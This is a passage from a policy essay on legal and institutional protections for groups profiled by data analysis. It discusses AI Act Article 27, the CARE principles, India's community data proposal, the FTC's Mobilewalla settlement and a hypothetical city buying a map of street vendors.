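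In the same volume, Mantelero proposes a stricter system. Companies would assess the social and ethical effects of large-scale data analysis as well as its risks to privacy, and a data protection authority would have to approve their plans. He points out that medicines already need this kind of authorisation. A compulsory fee with each application would fund the authority without letting companies influence it. The system would be a real check on group profiles, but an authority with thousands of applications might have little time for each.

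The AI Act's Article 27 comes closer to a group-level assessment. As adopted in 2024, it requires some users of high-risk AI systems to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must state which "categories of natural persons and groups" are likely to be affected, what harm each could suffer, and what they will do if it happens. The article does not limit these groups to people whose data the system uses.

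The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. An insurer that used such a system to turn down applicants by postcode would have to consider the residents of that postcode as an affected group. It would then have to report the results to the supervising authority, but would not need approval to go ahead.

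None of this applies yet, because the amended *Article 113* postpones this assessment too, until 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

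### Communities that control their own data

The *CARE principles*, published by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2019, are meant to protect Indigenous peoples as groups. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles cover data about Indigenous peoples and about their lands and resources, whether or not the data identify anyone. Researchers who follow them ask a people's own institutions for permission before collecting or reusing data. Under such a rule, the Havasupai tribe could have refused the studies of schizophrenia and migration even if the individual consent forms allowed them.

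The principles are not law, so they bind researchers only if a funder, a university or a tribe's own law requires it. They work best for peoples with a recognised government. Li and Knoblauch recommend them for disaster mapping, but people who have just fled a flood may have no institution that could exercise authority. Li and Knoblauch also want clear rules on whether the main owner of the data may be an emergency agency, an aid organisation or an insurer, none of which is the community itself.

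In July 2020, an Indian government committee chaired by Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan proposed giving rights of this kind to almost any group. It defined a community as people who share interests and purposes and interact socially or economically, even if only online. Such a community would have rights over non-personal data about it, including anonymised data, and a trustee would exercise them on its behalf.

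The proposal was at least as much about money as about protection, since the committee wanted Indian start-ups and public bodies to benefit from data that large companies held. The first version allowed a government ministry to be the trustee, which might be a poor guardian for people whom the government polices. A revised version in December 2020 allowed non-profit trustees and gave communities a right to reduce harm from data about them.

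The proposal never became law. In 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended one law for both personal and non-personal data, but the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. The act Parliament passed a year later covers only digital personal data.

Indian street vendors have some control under an older law, the Street Vendors Act of 2014. It requires cities to survey existing vendors and forbids evictions until the survey is complete and the vendors have received their certificates. Vendors elect at least 40 per cent of the members of each town vending committee from among themselves. Many cities have been slow to comply, but the act gives vendors a reason to want to be counted, because the survey is a step towards the right to trade.

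### Limits on release and use

Aid agencies already have rules for judging data by the harm it could cause. The 2021 *Data Responsibility Guidelines* from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian work, treat any data, personal or not, as sensitive if exposing it could cause harm in a particular context. Revealing a clinic's location may be harmless after an earthquake but dangerous in a war.

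The guidelines also call for agencies in the same crisis to agree on which data are sensitive and who may receive them. This might have prevented the harm in Raymond's hypothetical case, in which two agencies' separate publications led an armed group to a camp. But the agencies mostly supervise themselves, and people in such camps cannot enforce the guidelines.

Franchi and colleagues propose something similar for street photographs. Providers would share images only for a legitimate purpose and after a risk assessment, and a central database would record every use. Universities would set up boards to review such research, since existing ethics boards deal mainly with human subjects. The team's earlier study of police deployments, for example, was exempt from review. The researchers also want image tools that hide whatever reveals a group in a particular scene. They suggest using surveys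 to find out which uses people accept, with short scenarios that vary details such as who receives the pictures.

As precautions, the researchers used images more than a year old and promised to delete their trained models. They also wrote that they had chosen only groups for whom detection might have civil consequences, not criminal ones. But the same paper reports that New York police issued over 1,200 criminal summonses to street vendors in 2023, so a review board that relied on the researchers' description would have underestimated the risk.

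Regulators can also act against a company that already sells group profiles. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Mobilewalla, a Georgia data broker, of unfair practices. According to the complaint, the company had collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers, paired with precise locations, between January 2018 and June 2020. Some of the data came from automated auctions for advertising space, and Mobilewalla kept the data even when it lost the auction. It sorted people into audiences such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. In 2020 it also published inferences about the racial make-up of crowds that had protested over the police killing of George Floyd.

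Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The settlement with Mobilewalla, which became final in January 2025, forbids the company to sell location data from places such as clinics, churches, union offices and political gatherings. The company also may not collect data from advertising auctions except to take part in them.

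The settlement is narrower than the accusation because it covers precise location data about a device or consumer and binds only one company. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who soon became its chair, supported parts of the case but not the charge that sorting people by sensitive traits was unfair in itself. He argued that the law does not limit what a company may infer from data it obtained lawfully. On that view, the FTC can stop a broker from getting the data, but it can't stop the broker from using lawfully acquired data to profile a category of people.

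### A city agency buys the vendor map

Suppose a licensing agency in an EU city wants to buy a finished map of where street vendors work without permits, and that vendors there are in a similar situation to New York's. Franchi and colleagues report that New York has about 23,000 street vendors, 96 per cent of them immigrants, and that about three-quarters of its mobile food vendors have no permit. By October 2024 the city had issued around 4,600 permits for food carts and 500 for food trucks, and thousands of people were waiting for one.

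| Protection | What triggers it | Who can use it | Could it stop the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law | Disadvantage on a listed ground | Vendors, and often an equality body | Only with strong evidence about a protected group |
| Artificial immutability | A criterion that people cannot control | Nobody yet | Probably not, since vendors understand the permit rule |
| GDPR Article 80 | Unlawful use of personal data | A non-profit body | Not directly, but it could challenge the seller's use of the photographs |
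| Representative actions | A trader's breach that harms consumers | Approved consumer organisations | No, because vendors are harmed in their work |
| GDPR Article 35 | High-risk use of personal data | The data protection authority | Not directly, but it could change how the seller makes the map |
| AI Act Article 27 | A listed high-risk AI system | The supervising authority | No, because a food cart detector is not listed |
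| Community control | Data about a community | The community's institutions or trustee | Yes, if a law gave vendors such a body |
| Limits set by the provider | A request for data | The provider | Yes, if it refuses to sell for enforcement |
| A ban on unfair practices, as in the US | Substantial injury that people cannot avoid | The regulator | Perhaps, by acting against the seller |

The discrimination claim is weaker than one might expect from the 96 per cent figure. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. The vendors would have to show that the inspections particularly affect people of a certain ethnic origin, and the city could reply that its permit rule applies to everyone. The EU directive on ethnic discrimination also may not cover such inspections.

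Data protection law gives the agency a reason to buy an anonymous map that the company has already made, because the duty to carry out an assessment then falls on the company. If the agency commissions the map or buys the photographs, it may become responsible for the use of personal data and need its own assessment.

The provider is in the best position to refuse a sale, but it earns money from selling. Franchi and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to share broad patterns of street vending with a health authority, but inappropriate to share them with the police. A company could write this restriction into its contracts, but could also drop it when a large customer objects.

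A rule for the buyer would be harder to drop. Since 2018, Oakland, California, has required city agencies to get the council's approval, after a public process, before they acquire surveillance technology. The ordinance covers tools that handle information capable of being associated with "any individual or group", so it does not depend on personal data. It may not cover a finished map, which is a product of surveillance technology and not the technology itself. If it did, vendors could argue their case before the agency had the map, though the council might still approve it.

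### Who speaks for the vendors

A vendors' association could use some of these protections, but it may not represent every vendor. If permit holders run it, they may welcome inspectors who drive away competitors without permits. If 2,000 of a city's 23,000 vendors belonged to the association and 1,200 of them voted to accept the map, about 5 per cent of the city's vendors would have decided for everyone.

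One safeguard, drawn from Pagallo's procedural remedy, is to let the association object, complain and sue, but not consent on anyone's behalf. Poor leaders might then fail to protect the members, but they could not sign away the members' rights. An unrepresentative association could still block a map that most vendors want. Elections like those for India's vending committees reduce this risk, but only for people who can find one another. People who cannot, such as the owners of red Opels and terriers, would have little means of holding an outside body to account.

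### What should not stay hidden

Group protection could also shield wrongdoing. Police officers are a category too, and dashcam photographs can reveal where they patrol. If vendors could veto a map of their trade, the police might demand a veto over maps of their patrols. An employer could try to use group protection to suppress figures showing that it underpays a minority.

A rule based on harm deals with this better than a general right to secrecy. Past patrol patterns reveal how a public body uses its power, and publishing them is unlikely to make an officer lose her livelihood. A live map of every patrol car could endanger officers, so the rule could treat it differently. Pagallo also wants data protection to focus on harm, and he calls protecting data for their own sake "data fetishism".

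The city could answer that selling without a permit is also wrongdoing, but a limit on buying the map would still let inspectors walk down the street and check permits. Franchi and colleagues worry about "perfect enforcement". In their account, New York's vendors were able to establish themselves gradually and win enough local support for advocates to campaign for reform. This is a good reason to enforce a rule less strictly if it may be unfair, but a much weaker one if the rule protects other people, as food hygiene rules do.

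### Research that restrictions would block

In 2002 the Navajo Nation declared a moratorium on genetic research, partly over concerns about how researchers might use the samples. The moratorium protected members from findings they had never agreed to, but it also kept them out of studies that might have improved their medical care. Li and Knoblauch describe a similar danger in disaster response. A program that learns from past data may give priority to wealthy, well-documented neighbourhoods, and rules that prevent poorer ones from being mapped could make this worse.

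Slow review can also do harm. A board that meets once a month cannot help a team that has to find flooded villages today. Authorities could approve some emergency uses in advance, with a fixed list of recipients and a date for deleting the data, and review other projects more slowly.

Franchi and colleagues would let aid organisations use street images to map where homeless encampments move, so that crisis teams can reach people who need support. They would limit access to agreed recipients and give the affected groups a say. But an agreement limiting access may not withstand a court order sought by a city that wants to clear the tents. An aid organisation can reduce this risk by deleting the map once its teams no longer need it.
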